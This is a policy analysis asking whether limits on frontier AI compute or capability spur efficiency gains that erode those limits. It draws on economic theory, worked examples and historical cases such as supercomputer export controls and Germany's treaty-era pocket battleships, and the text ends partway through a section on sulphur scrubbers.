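# Do limits on AI capability drive efficiency gains that undermine them?

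## What is a capability ceiling, and how could it undermine itself?

A capability ceiling is a rule or agreement that forbids companies from training, running or releasing artificial intelligence (AI) above a stated level of computing power, hardware or measured ability. Governments can set one by law or treaty, and the leading laboratories can adopt one among themselves. Supporters hope to gain time to understand and control the strongest systems before anyone builds stronger ones. The idea gathered support in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back tools for deliberately "pacing" automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean control over when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability.

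A capability ceiling could undermine itself because it blocks one route to better AI without reducing demand for better AI. Researchers barred from using more computing power have a reason to look for ways of doing more with less. If they find them, the capability that the rule held back becomes cheap enough for people who could never have afforded to build it before. The ceiling would then have sped up the spread of the capability it was meant to contain.

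### How developers build a model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which developers train in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, trainers give the model tasks and reward it for good results, such as a program that runs or a correct answer in physics. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, which takes more computation when the model reasons at length before it answers.

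Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses ten trillion trillion operations. In an early set of answers about its AI law, the European Commission estimated that a run of this size would cost tens of millions of euros.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given performance on fixed hardware. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a developer can now achieve with 10^25 FLOP what used to require 3 × 10^25. Researchers would say the new training run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

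Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

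The worry about ceilings rests on developers' ability to trade these inputs against one another. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the compute-optimal amount for inference can usually cut training compute about a hundredfold and keep the same performance. They warn that the exact exchange rate is uncertain because such estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the saving. Still, a rule that counts only training FLOP misses much of what contributes to capability.

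### What a ceiling can restrict

Proposals differ in which input or output they limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys limits on compute and chips, including proposed tamper-proof caps that would halt a chip after a set number of operations. US Senate negotiators were discussing a draft bill that would limit the release of AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests a limit tied to pretraining loss.

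| What the limit restricts | Example | Date | In force? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | "Global Compute Pause Button", with FLOP caps enforced in the chip (described by Ansari) | Proposed by April 2026 | No | Better algorithms, more inference |
| Access to chips | US controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China | October 2022, revised October 2023 | Yes | Weaker chips in larger numbers, rented computing |
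| Public release | Senate draft that would let Washington block unsafe models (reported by Stan) | September 2026 | No, a draft | Training, and use inside the company |
| Measured ability | Common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures (Pachocki) | November 2026 | No, a proposal | Reinforcement learning, if the limit counts only loss |

The chip controls are the only entry that binds anyone today, and they are an odd ceiling. They restrict what a Chinese laboratory can buy from American suppliers and their partners, but the laboratory may still train as strong a model as it can on the hardware it has.

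Some proposals limit how companies use their computing power. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government could require companies to spend, for example, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Another option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. They would prefer to cap risk itself, as judged by outside assessors, at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

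Any of these needs a measurable threshold. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises this problem for bills that would pause "recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves the process that produces better AI. For example, would a company break the rule if an engineer used a coding agent to tidy up a training pipeline? Lorica doubts that such a ban would prohibit anything in particular without a workable definition.

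### Thresholds are not ceilings

Most existing AI law is milder than a capability ceiling. It lets developers continue past a set threshold, but they must then take on duties such as testing or reporting.

The European Union's AI Act is the leading case. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure against theft. A provider may argue that its model is less capable than its training compute suggests, and the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold. These rules do not forbid a company to train a model with 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

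These obligations have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the obligations began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). This power comes closest to a ceiling, but the Commission would apply it to one model at a time, whereas a ceiling would rule out all models above a set level of capability.

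California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It requires developers above the threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that the state is still working out how to implement the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law yet sets a substantive standard that a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general ability of its time, must meet before release. That may change, because in September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory verification, embedded auditors and kill switches. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise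 Institute, a Washington think tank, describes all three states' laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Executive Order 14110 set a federal reporting threshold, also at 10^26 operations, in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Thresholds can still change developers' behaviour a little. Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that a FLOP threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under the threshold" without making them safer. But staying below a threshold only saves a developer some paperwork and testing, whereas under a ceiling the developer must stay below the limit to build the model at all. Evidence about thresholds therefore probably understates how hard developers would work to get around a ceiling.

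European legislators anticipated part of the problem. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold where necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. As budgets grow, more models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to move it to 10^26. But as algorithms improve, a given ability needs fewer operations, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator who only wants to watch the few leading models can raise the threshold, while one who wants to keep a particular ability out of reach has to keep lowering it.

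### Three claims inside the worry

The argument that a capability ceiling undermines itself combines three claims: a ceiling redirects research effort toward efficiency, efficiency gains reduce the resources needed to reach a given capability, and lower resource requirements spread that capability to more developers. Each claim could be true while the others are false.

**Redirection** is the claim that a limit moves research effort from the capped input to something else. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises Anthropic's version, which is that a cap on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train. The claim is plausible, but a shift in research after a limit would not show that the limit caused it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*,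 described major companies turning from ever larger pretraining towards reasoning at inference time by January 2025, and no ceiling had caused that shift.

**Cheapening** is the claim that the redirected research makes the capped ability cheaper than it would otherwise have been. This does not follow from redirection, because researchers might move into work that raises ability without lowering its cost, or that leads nowhere. A ceiling may also slow the search for efficient methods, because it can keep researchers from running the large experiments that show which methods work at scale, and from using the strongest models, which now do part of the research.

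**Spread** is the claim that the cheaper ability then reaches many actors. This depends largely on whether laboratories publish their methods, whether someone steals them, and whether anyone releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. It also depends on price. If a training run costs tens of millions of euros, a tenfold saving still leaves a bill in the millions, which a start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not. A ceiling can also slow spread. Lifland and colleagues argue that domestic limits in the United States would slow Chinese companies as well, since they would have weaker American models to copy from and less advanced algorithms to steal.

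### Baseline and induced erosion

Any fixed ceiling on compute becomes less effective over time, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls even without a ceiling. This fall is called baseline erosion. Induced erosion is any further fall that the ceiling causes, and only this can count as the ceiling undermining itself.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP to train today and that a treaty caps training at 10^26. Suppose also that without the treaty algorithmic efficiency would triple every year. If C is the present cost, L the limit and g the yearly gain in efficiency, the ability slips under the limit after

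T = ln(C / L) / ln(g)

years. With a tenfold gap and g = 3, that is about 2.1 years. Now let the treaty spur researchers on, so that g rises to 4. The ability slips under after about 1.7 years, roughly five months sooner. After two years training it takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP where it would have taken 1.1 × 10^26, and that factor of about 1.8 is the induced erosion. If the treaty instead hampers research and g drops to 2.5, the ceiling lasts about 2.5 years, and induced erosion is negative.

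In this example the ceiling fails within about two years even if it redirects nobody. Baseline erosion is therefore a reason to tighten a limit on a schedule, or to treat it as a delay of fixed length. Only the five months would be a reason to think the limit had backfired, and they would have to be weighed against whatever delay it had already produced.

Baseline erosion is already visible in the figures for 2026. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2024. Two years later, frontier models are far stronger, and many still use less than that. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often much less. No rule prohibited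 Anthropic from using more. California does attach duties to that threshold, but they are too light to explain much of the reduction in compute.

Erosion can also stay hidden for a while. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect companies under a cap on pretraining to keep improving their algorithms without using them in larger runs. This creates an overhang, a store of unused methods that somebody could leak or steal, or that a company could use immediately when the cap lifts. An overhang need not contain any induced erosion, since companies might have developed all of those methods without the cap. Larsen and colleagues add that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and on balance they favour the cap.

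Nobody can observe the same years both with and without a ceiling, so any estimate of induced erosion needs a credible guess at how fast efficiency would have improved without one. That baseline rate can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no ceiling in force. Loss reflects bigger budgets as well as better methods, so it is not a pure measure of efficiency. But if a treaty capping compute had begun in January 2026, anyone who simply compared the years before and after would have attributed the whole acceleration to the treaty.

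## Why would a limit on one path turn research to another?

A ceiling causes extra erosion only if it leads developers to find efficient methods sooner than they otherwise would. Economists have long had a reason to expect this. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that the inventions will use less of whichever input has become relatively expensive. *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu 2010) starts from that passage and traces the idea through economic history. H. J. Habakkuk held that nineteenth-century American manufacturers mechanised faster than British ones because they were short of workers. Robert Allen gave a similar account of the Industrial Revolution, arguing that the spinning jenny was much more profitable in Britain than in France or India because it saved labour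 and British wages were high.

In AI the scarce input would be computing power. A cap makes compute beyond the limit legally unavailable at any price, so by Hicks's reasoning developers should look for algorithms that need less. Later work shows that this reasoning holds only under certain conditions, which AI may not meet.

### Scarce inputs and abundant ones

Acemoglu (2001), in *Directed Technical Change*, distinguishes two forces that influence which of two inputs an inventor tries to use better. The price effect favours the scarce input. Goods made with it are expensive, so a method that gets more out of it earns more. The market-size effect favours the abundant input, because more users will want a method that works with it.

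Which force wins depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how readily producers replace one input with the other when their relative price changes. For a given state of technology, the payoff to improving input 1 relative to input 2 varies with

(supply of input 1 / supply of input 2)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose a limit halves the supply of compute relative to researchers. If σ is 0.5, the two are poor substitutes, the exponent is −1, and the payoff to stretching compute doubles. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5 and the payoff falls by about 30%, because inventors gain more by working on the input that is still plentiful. Hicks's prediction therefore holds only if compute is hard to replace.

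Even then, a change in the direction of research need not speed up progress as a whole. The main theorem in Acemoglu's 2010 paper is that scarcity of an input encourages technical advance if better technology lowers the input's marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it), and discourages advance if better technology raises it. A machine that does a spinner's work makes one more spinner less useful, so a shortage of spinners encourages people to invent such machines.

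A better algorithm makes each chip more useful. If effective compute is E = A × K, where K is the compute a developer buys and A is algorithmic efficiency, then one more unit of compute adds A units of effective compute. On the simplest reading of Acemoglu's theorem, scarce compute should then slow the search for better algorithms. His intuition is that scarcity leaves fewer users for a new method and less profit to pay for it.

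### Regulation as a spur

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, made a bolder claim about pollution rules. They argued that well-designed standards can prompt innovations that recover some of the cost of compliance, and sometimes more than all of it. They call these savings "innovation offsets". Economists have long objected that if an improvement is profitable, firms should not need a regulator to make them adopt it.

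Porter and van der Linde reply that managers have limited attention and poor information, so firms still miss many profitable improvements. They cite Green Lights, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency. Nearly 80% of its lighting upgrades paid for themselves within two years, yet firms had not made them before joining. They also cite the defence company Raytheon, which had to stop cleaning its circuit boards with ozone-depleting chemicals. Its scientists at first thought this impossible, but the substitute they chose raised average quality and cut operating costs.

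They also expect strict rules to produce more innovation than lax ones. A firm can meet a lax rule by treating its waste after producing it, but a strict rule forces it to redesign the process. If the same holds for AI, that is another reason to expect more innovation from a ceiling than from a reporting threshold.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, answered that such offsets are special cases, and tiny compared with the cost of controlling pollution. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they compared the $102 billion the United States spent on pollution control in 1992 with estimated offsets of less than $2 billion. Porter and van der Linde had conceded that no number of cases can prove that firms can always offset the cost by innovating. Their cases do show that offsets happen, but a forecast about AI would need evidence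 that offsets are common.

Acemoglu calls the theoretical foundations of Porter's hypothesis unclear and formalises the $10 bill objection. In a competitive economy where every firm chooses its own technology and no knowledge spills over, firms have already picked the technology that maximises net output. Scarcity can push them to a different one, but a small push of this kind cannot leave the economy better off. A gain requires spillovers between firms or a supplier with market power. AI has both, so his result does not rule out a gain there.

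Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that AI companies have passed up easy savings and favoured scale because using more resources is the simpler way to improve performance. They propose a tradable cap on the compute that companies use to serve customers, which would let firms that ran their models more efficiently sell their spare allowances. But they also report that Google cut emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold without such a cap. Compute is among the largest costs of any leading laboratory, so it already has a strong reason to look for savings.

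Their theorem shows that a price on compute reduces its use, but it does not cover innovation. They assume that a model's loss is 1/x^k when the company uses x operations, that each operation costs a, and that under the scheme each also uses up an allowance worth b. The company's best choice then falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) operations to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, it falls from 10 to 5, and the loss doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. The company in their analysis cannot spend money on research to find a better k.

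### A worked example

Adding research spending to the model takes only one more line. Let a company have a budget of 300 to divide between compute K and research R, and let efficiency grow as the square root of research, A = √R. Then

E = √R × K, with R + K = 300

At the best split between research and compute, one more unit of either adds the same amount to E. An extra unit of compute adds √R, and an extra unit of research adds K/(2√R). Setting these equal gives K = 2R, so R = 100 and K = 200. Efficiency is then 10 and effective compute is 2,000.

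If K is capped at 50 and the company spends the rest of its budget on research, R rises from 100 to 250 and A rises from 10 to 15.8, a factor of 1.58. But K has fallen to a quarter of what it was, so E drops to 791, about 0.40 of its old level. Research spending has risen, as Hicks would predict, but not by enough to offset the cap. To bring E back to 2,000 with 50 units of compute, the company would need an efficiency of 40. That takes research spending of 1,600, which is sixteen times what it spent before the cap and more than five times its whole budget.

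The square root is a cautious choice because it implies only 0.5 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates about 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He measures research input by staff growth, and efficiency mainly by how cheaply models run, so his estimate applies only roughly to training. He compares it with central estimates from earlier work, which range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

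With an exponent of 1.07 instead of 0.5, the company would spend a little over half its budget on research before the cap, and the cap would leave it with about 0.58 of its old effective compute. With 1.89, it would keep about 0.76. No exponent takes this figure above 1 on the same budget, because the company could have bought 50 units of compute and 250 of research before the cap and chose a better split. The figure could exceed 1 only if the company had overlooked a better way to divide its budget.

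That is reassuring about the capped company, but much less so about everyone else. Efficiency has risen by a factor of 1.58, which is the induced erosion in this example, so the ability that used to take 200 units of compute now takes about 126. An outsider who learns the new methods and is free to use 200 units reaches an effective compute of about 3,160, more than anybody had before the cap. Efficiency rises by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 whichever exponent one uses.

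This may overstate the speed of the effect, because Tadepalli's estimate concerns cumulative research, which includes what a company did before the cap. Suppose a company has accumulated 900 units of research when the cap arrives, then adds 250 in the first year instead of 100. Its stock is 1,150 instead of 1,000. Efficiency is then only 7% higher than without the cap if it grows with the square root of cumulative research, or 16% higher if the exponent is 1.07. The full factor of 1.58 would take many years of redirected spending to appear.

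The budget matters as much as the exponent. If the cap reduces the company's revenue and its budget falls to 150, it spends 50 on compute and 100 on research, the same amount it spent on research before. Efficiency stays at 10, and effective compute falls to 500. In this example, research grows only if the company keeps more than half of its old budget.

A company might also decide not to spend the freed money at all, and then the outcome depends on what extra effective compute is worth to it:

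- If revenue is proportional to E, a lower cap makes research less attractive, because each improvement in efficiency applies to fewer chips. Cutting the compute allowance from 200 to 50 cuts the research worth paying for to a sixteenth.
- If revenue rises with the logarithm of E, so that every doubling is worth the same, the cap has no effect on research spending.
- If revenue flattens faster than that, the cap raises research. Where each doubling of E halves the remaining distance to some maximum revenue, research spending rises about 2.5 times.

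In the first case, Acemoglu's theorem applies directly and scarcity discourages invention. The third case fits a company that must reach a certain standard to stay in business and gains little by exceeding it. Nobody has good evidence on which case describes the leading laboratories, but their investors are willing to pay for ever larger training runs, which suggests that the investors do not expect returns to flatten soon.

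### Caps on inputs and caps on outputs

A compute cap limits an input, so a company can legally build a stronger model only by improving efficiency, and every gain goes toward that. If the limit is instead on a model's ability or release, then once the model reaches it, a better training method can save the company money but can't earn it anything by making the model stronger.

In the worked example, suppose that instead of capping compute, a regulator forbids any model above an effective compute of 791, the level reached under the compute cap. The company is free to reach that level however it likes, and the cheapest way is to spend 54 on research and 108 on compute. It then spends less on research than it would with no limit, and has 138 of its original budget left over.

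| Limit | Research R | Compute K | Efficiency A | Effective compute E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, budget 300 | 100 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Compute capped at 50, budget 300 | 250 | 50 | 15.8 | 791 |
| Compute capped at 50, budget 150 | 100 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Ability capped at E = 791 | 54 | 108 | 7.3 | 791 |

Two limits that allow the same model can therefore push training research in opposite directions. But the table leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which a company under an ability cap would try to reduce so that it could compete on price. Suppose serving research has the same returns as training research, so that the cost of an answer is inversely proportional to the square root of what the company spends on that research. An eightfold rise in usage then makes it worth spending four times as much, which halves the cost of each answer. A permitted model would keep getting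 cheaper to run for as long as its usage grew.

Whether cheaper service at the permitted level brings the forbidden level closer depends on the kind of advance that made it cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, distinguishes two effects. An advance has a performance effect if it lets the largest training runs produce more capable models, and an access effect if it lets more people reach a level that somebody has already reached. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, has mostly an access effect. An ability cap steers research toward advances like distillation, because a company that may not exceed the cap gains nothing from a performance effect.

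The separation is not clean, since some methods that make a permitted model cheaper to run would also work on a stronger one. Lower running costs also allow more copies. Tadepalli argues that copies of a weaker model cannot make up for tasks it is unable to do at all, just as no number of first-year computer science students adds up to one exceptional researcher. If he is right, cheap permitted models spread the permitted ability widely without reproducing the forbidden one. But if many copies working together can do what one stronger model does, the limit loses much of its meaning.

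Under a release cap, a company still benefits from developing a model stronger than the cap allows it to release, because it can use the model internally, for instance to speed up its own research. A company that expects the cap to be temporary has a further reason to keep improving its models, because it can sell them later. A cap on pretraining loss, of the kind Pachocki suggests, acts as an output cap on that stage of training but does not limit the later stages.

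### What could weaken the effect

A cap that covers experiments limits the compute that extra research spending can buy. Its effect on research therefore depends on how easily researchers can substitute for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this from four laboratories' spending. One model gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means substitution is easy, while another gave about zero, which means there is almost none. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that caps alone would not slow algorithmic progress much.

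A cap on the size of each training run leaves a laboratory's remaining chips free for experiments, and may even release some that it would have used for larger runs. A cap on the chips themselves restricts both training and experiments. The worked example assumes the milder cap, on training runs, since research in the example costs money but uses no capped compute.

Laboratories under a ceiling may also lack the help of stronger models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find the next algorithms. It notes that under a hard ceiling on capability, algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while capability did not. But if the ceiling also limited the laboratories' internal models, it would break the loop. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate only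 if each discovery made the next one easier, and the historical estimates the paper cites suggest that discoveries get harder.

Profits are the second weak point, as the example with a budget of 150 shows. Cunningham and colleagues add a longer loop, in which AI's output pays for more compute and data. A ceiling that keeps the most valuable products off the market slows that loop too. It is hard to say how far budgets would fall, because the leading companies spend investors' money in the hope of later revenue, and investors' reactions would depend on how long they expected the limit to last. A limit that binds every competitor might even protect profits by ending an expensive race to train the largest model.

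Discoveries also spread to rivals. Bornstein and Bedi observe that once academics or small companies publish a new method, the industry leaders adopt it at a larger scale. This lowers a capped company's return on research, because the company pays for the discovery and its rivals share the benefit. Whoever owns the most compute benefits most, since a gain in A is worth more when it multiplies a larger K. A capped American company that published its methods would thus help an uncapped foreign one more than it helped itself.

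Leaks therefore have two opposite effects on a ceiling. The prospect of a leak discourages companies from doing the research or leads them to keep it secret, but if the research happens anyway, a leak spreads it. Induced erosion would be worst where companies can keep a method to themselves long enough to profit from it, but not much longer.

### Cheaper AI and the demand for compute

Efficiency gains also change how much compute people want. When DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released a strong model in early 2025 that had taken unusually little compute to train, many commentators predicted that companies would buy fewer chips. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it. A few weeks later, Epoch AI agreed that spending would rise but thought the paradox was a poor argument for it,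 because in modern energy markets the rebound in consumption is usually too small to cancel the savings.

Epoch AI's argument again depends on the elasticity of substitution, this time between AI and everything else in the economy. If the elasticity is above one, firms respond to cheaper AI by using it in place of other things, and they spend a larger share of their money on it. If it is below one, they keep the savings and the share falls. Both have happened in computing. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, but it has shrunk relative to the economy since the dot-com crash, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one.

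For AI, Epoch AI expects the first pattern to last. Compute spending rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Epoch AI also expects AI to replace human labour across much of the economy. In the United States labour earns about 60% of GDP, while all computing hardware accounts for about 0.6%, so hardware spending has room to rise a hundredfold. The historical correlation rules out the claim that better algorithms always mean fewer chips. It doesn't show that better algorithms caused the growth in spending, which might have happened with slower algorithmic progress too, for other reasons such as the success of chatbots.

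Under a compute cap, the rebound makes extra chips more valuable to a company as its methods improve, so pressure on the limit grows. In the worked example, the uncapped company gets the same benefit from one more unit of compute as from one more unit of research. Under the cap, with R at 250 and K at 50, a unit of compute is worth ten times as much as a unit of research. The company would pay up to ten times the market price for chips beyond its allowance, which indicates how hard it would lobby, relocate or cheat to get them.

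The rebound would probably fade under a cap on ability. Epoch AI describes a saturated market, where nearly everyone already has a good enough model for routine tasks, so a method that runs the model with half the compute mainly reduces total computation. A cap could create that kind of market once people had found most of the uses for the permitted models. Companies would then hold chips they no longer needed, and those chips would add to the overhang if the cap were ever lifted.

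Rebound spending can also make a limit harder to enforce. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that as training becomes more efficient, people can eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If cheaper AI also leads the world to buy many more chips, there will be more of these clusters to find.

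## How did innovation respond to earlier limits on technology?

Theory does not settle how much a limit would be eroded by the innovation it induces, because that depends on how easily developers can replace compute and how much money they keep under a cap. However, economists and historians have recorded how inventors responded when governments limited other technologies. Six cases are useful here: US controls on supercomputer exports, a weight limit on German warships, pollution rules for American power stations, fuel economy standards for cars, the energy efficiency of household appliances, and labour law for French firms. In each case, it is hard to separate what the limit caused from what would have happened anyway.

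### Supercomputer exports

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, added a joint arrangement for those machines. At first they used a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they began counting any machine rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops) or more as a supercomputer. Officials calculated this rating from the computer's hardware.

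McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, trace how that number rose. Washington raised it to 1,500 Mtops in 1994 and, for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China, to 7,000 in 1996. Further increases took it to 12,300, 20,000, 28,000, 85,000 and, in 2002, 190,000. The limit had grown nearly a thousandfold in eleven years, doubling about every thirteen months. In 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, at least four times the speed that had defined a supercomputer ten years earlier.

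*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) explained why the threshold kept moving. The Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned the study to find a sensible threshold. It introduced the "lower bound of controllability", the speed of the most powerful computers whose spread governments and manufacturers cannot realistically prevent. A computer is hard to control if it is small, dealers rather than the manufacturer sell it, thousands of units are in use, and the owner can upgrade it alone. Silicon Graphics, for example, sold a two-processor version of one machine for $128,000 and an 18-processor version for $1.2 million. Owners of such machines could add processors by plugging in new boards, and the manufacturer might never know.

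Goodman and colleagues estimated that a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it went on sale, once a second-hand market had formed. They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Goodman and colleagues also observed that the minimum computing power needed for a military application, such as designing a stealth aircraft, tends to fall as algorithms improve. They pictured the applications as stalactites hanging above a rising floor of computers whose export could not be controlled. Once the floor reaches a stalactite's tip, export controls can no longer deny that application to anyone. In their judgement, this had already happened by 1995 for the design of a working nuclear weapon. In the terms used for AI, this is baseline erosion, with better hardware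 raising the floor and better algorithms lowering the tips.

The controls led to some invention. India bought an American Cray supercomputer for its weather bureau in 1986, but the security conditions kept other scientists from using it. Because of these conditions and the cost of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own from ordinary commercial processors linked in parallel. Their Param 8600 of 1992 had a peak speed of about 1,500 million operations per second, roughly the threshold Washington set two years later. India later installed more than 30 Param machines at home and abroad, including in Canada, France and Germany. Soviet and Chinese engineers also linked many processors together, largely because their own industries could not make fast ones.

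But American companies pushed computer speeds past the threshold. Workstation makers adopted parallel processing to sell to businesses, and the speed of their multiprocessor machines grew about a hundredfold within three years. By 1995 these machines had overtaken most, if not all, of the Russian, Chinese and Indian projects. Nearly all the erosion was therefore baseline. Param was impressive, but the induced part was small by comparison.

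Some of the loosening may have been premature. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, criticised the Stanford team for offering no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable. GAO's inquiries suggested that countries such as Russia and China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from non-American suppliers without restrictions. Agencies also gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine. But an exporter had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a House committee reported in 1999 that Chinese users were linking weaker machines to get around the limit. Stanford's follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (CISAC, 1998), concluded that the controls were still viable, "although much weaker than in the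 past".

Limits on AI closely resemble the supercomputer export rules in using a count of operations as a proxy for a dangerous ability, but they differ in whom they bind. The export rules restricted foreign buyers and left American manufacturers free to build faster machines every year, which made the threshold obsolete. A domestic ceiling on AI capability would also bind the leading developers, so it could slow the advance of the baseline, which the supercomputer rules never tried to do.

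### The pocket battleships

The Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany to replace its old battleships only with vessels of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies meant to limit the German navy to little more than a coastal force. However, as *List of heavy cruisers of Germany* notes, the treaty did not restrict the calibre of the ships' main guns.

German designers exploited the omission in the three ships of the Deutschland class. They chose diesel engines, which saved weight, and welded 90% of the hull where shipbuilders normally used rivets. Welding cut the hull's weight by 15%, and the designers used the weight saved for guns and armour. The ships had heavier guns than any existing cruiser, and the British nicknamed them "pocket battleships".

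They were also overweight. Germany officially declared all three to be within the limit, and at least one American newspaper believed it. meerajcode11 (2015), in *Design Deutschland-class cruiser*, a blog page that reproduces encyclopedia text, gives their standard displacements, which leave out fuel:

| Ship | Standard displacement (long tons) | Excess over 10,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | 10,600 | 6% |
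| Admiral Scheer | 11,550 | 16% |
| Admiral Graf Spee | 12,340 | 23% |

The ships displaced between about 13,700 and 16,000 tons when fully loaded. NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* gives the ship's true displacement as about 14,000 tons but doesn't specify whether this includes fuel.

A rough calculation suggests that Graf Spee owed more to cheating than to ingenuity. If the hull made up half of the ship's standard displacement, which is probably an overestimate, a riveted hull would have weighed about 1,100 tons more than the welded one. The ship exceeded the limit by 2,340 tons, more than twice what welding saved. Counting the diesel engines would narrow the gap but is unlikely to close it.

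This is the clearest of the six cases of a limit shaping the technology it restricted, because Germany would have had little reason to put such large guns on such a small ship if it had been allowed to build a bigger one. The ships partly defeated the treaty's aim because they could threaten merchant traffic far from home, though Germany had only three of them and a full-size battleship would still have outgunned each one.

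Like a tonnage limit, a compute cap leaves the other ingredients of strength unrestricted. Warships were harder to copy, though, because a foreign navy that learned the German welding method would still have needed steel, a shipyard and several years for each ship. Cheating would probably be easier with AI, since foreign officers could at least see Graf Spee in harbour, while little of a training run is visible from outside the data centre.

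### Scrubbers and sulphur permits

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. In 1977, the US Congress required most new coal-burning power plants to install scrubbers, which wash the gas out of the exhaust, and usually to remove 90% of it. Congress wanted to protect miners in regions with high-sulphur coal, because power companies would otherwise have switched to cleaner coal from elsewhere.

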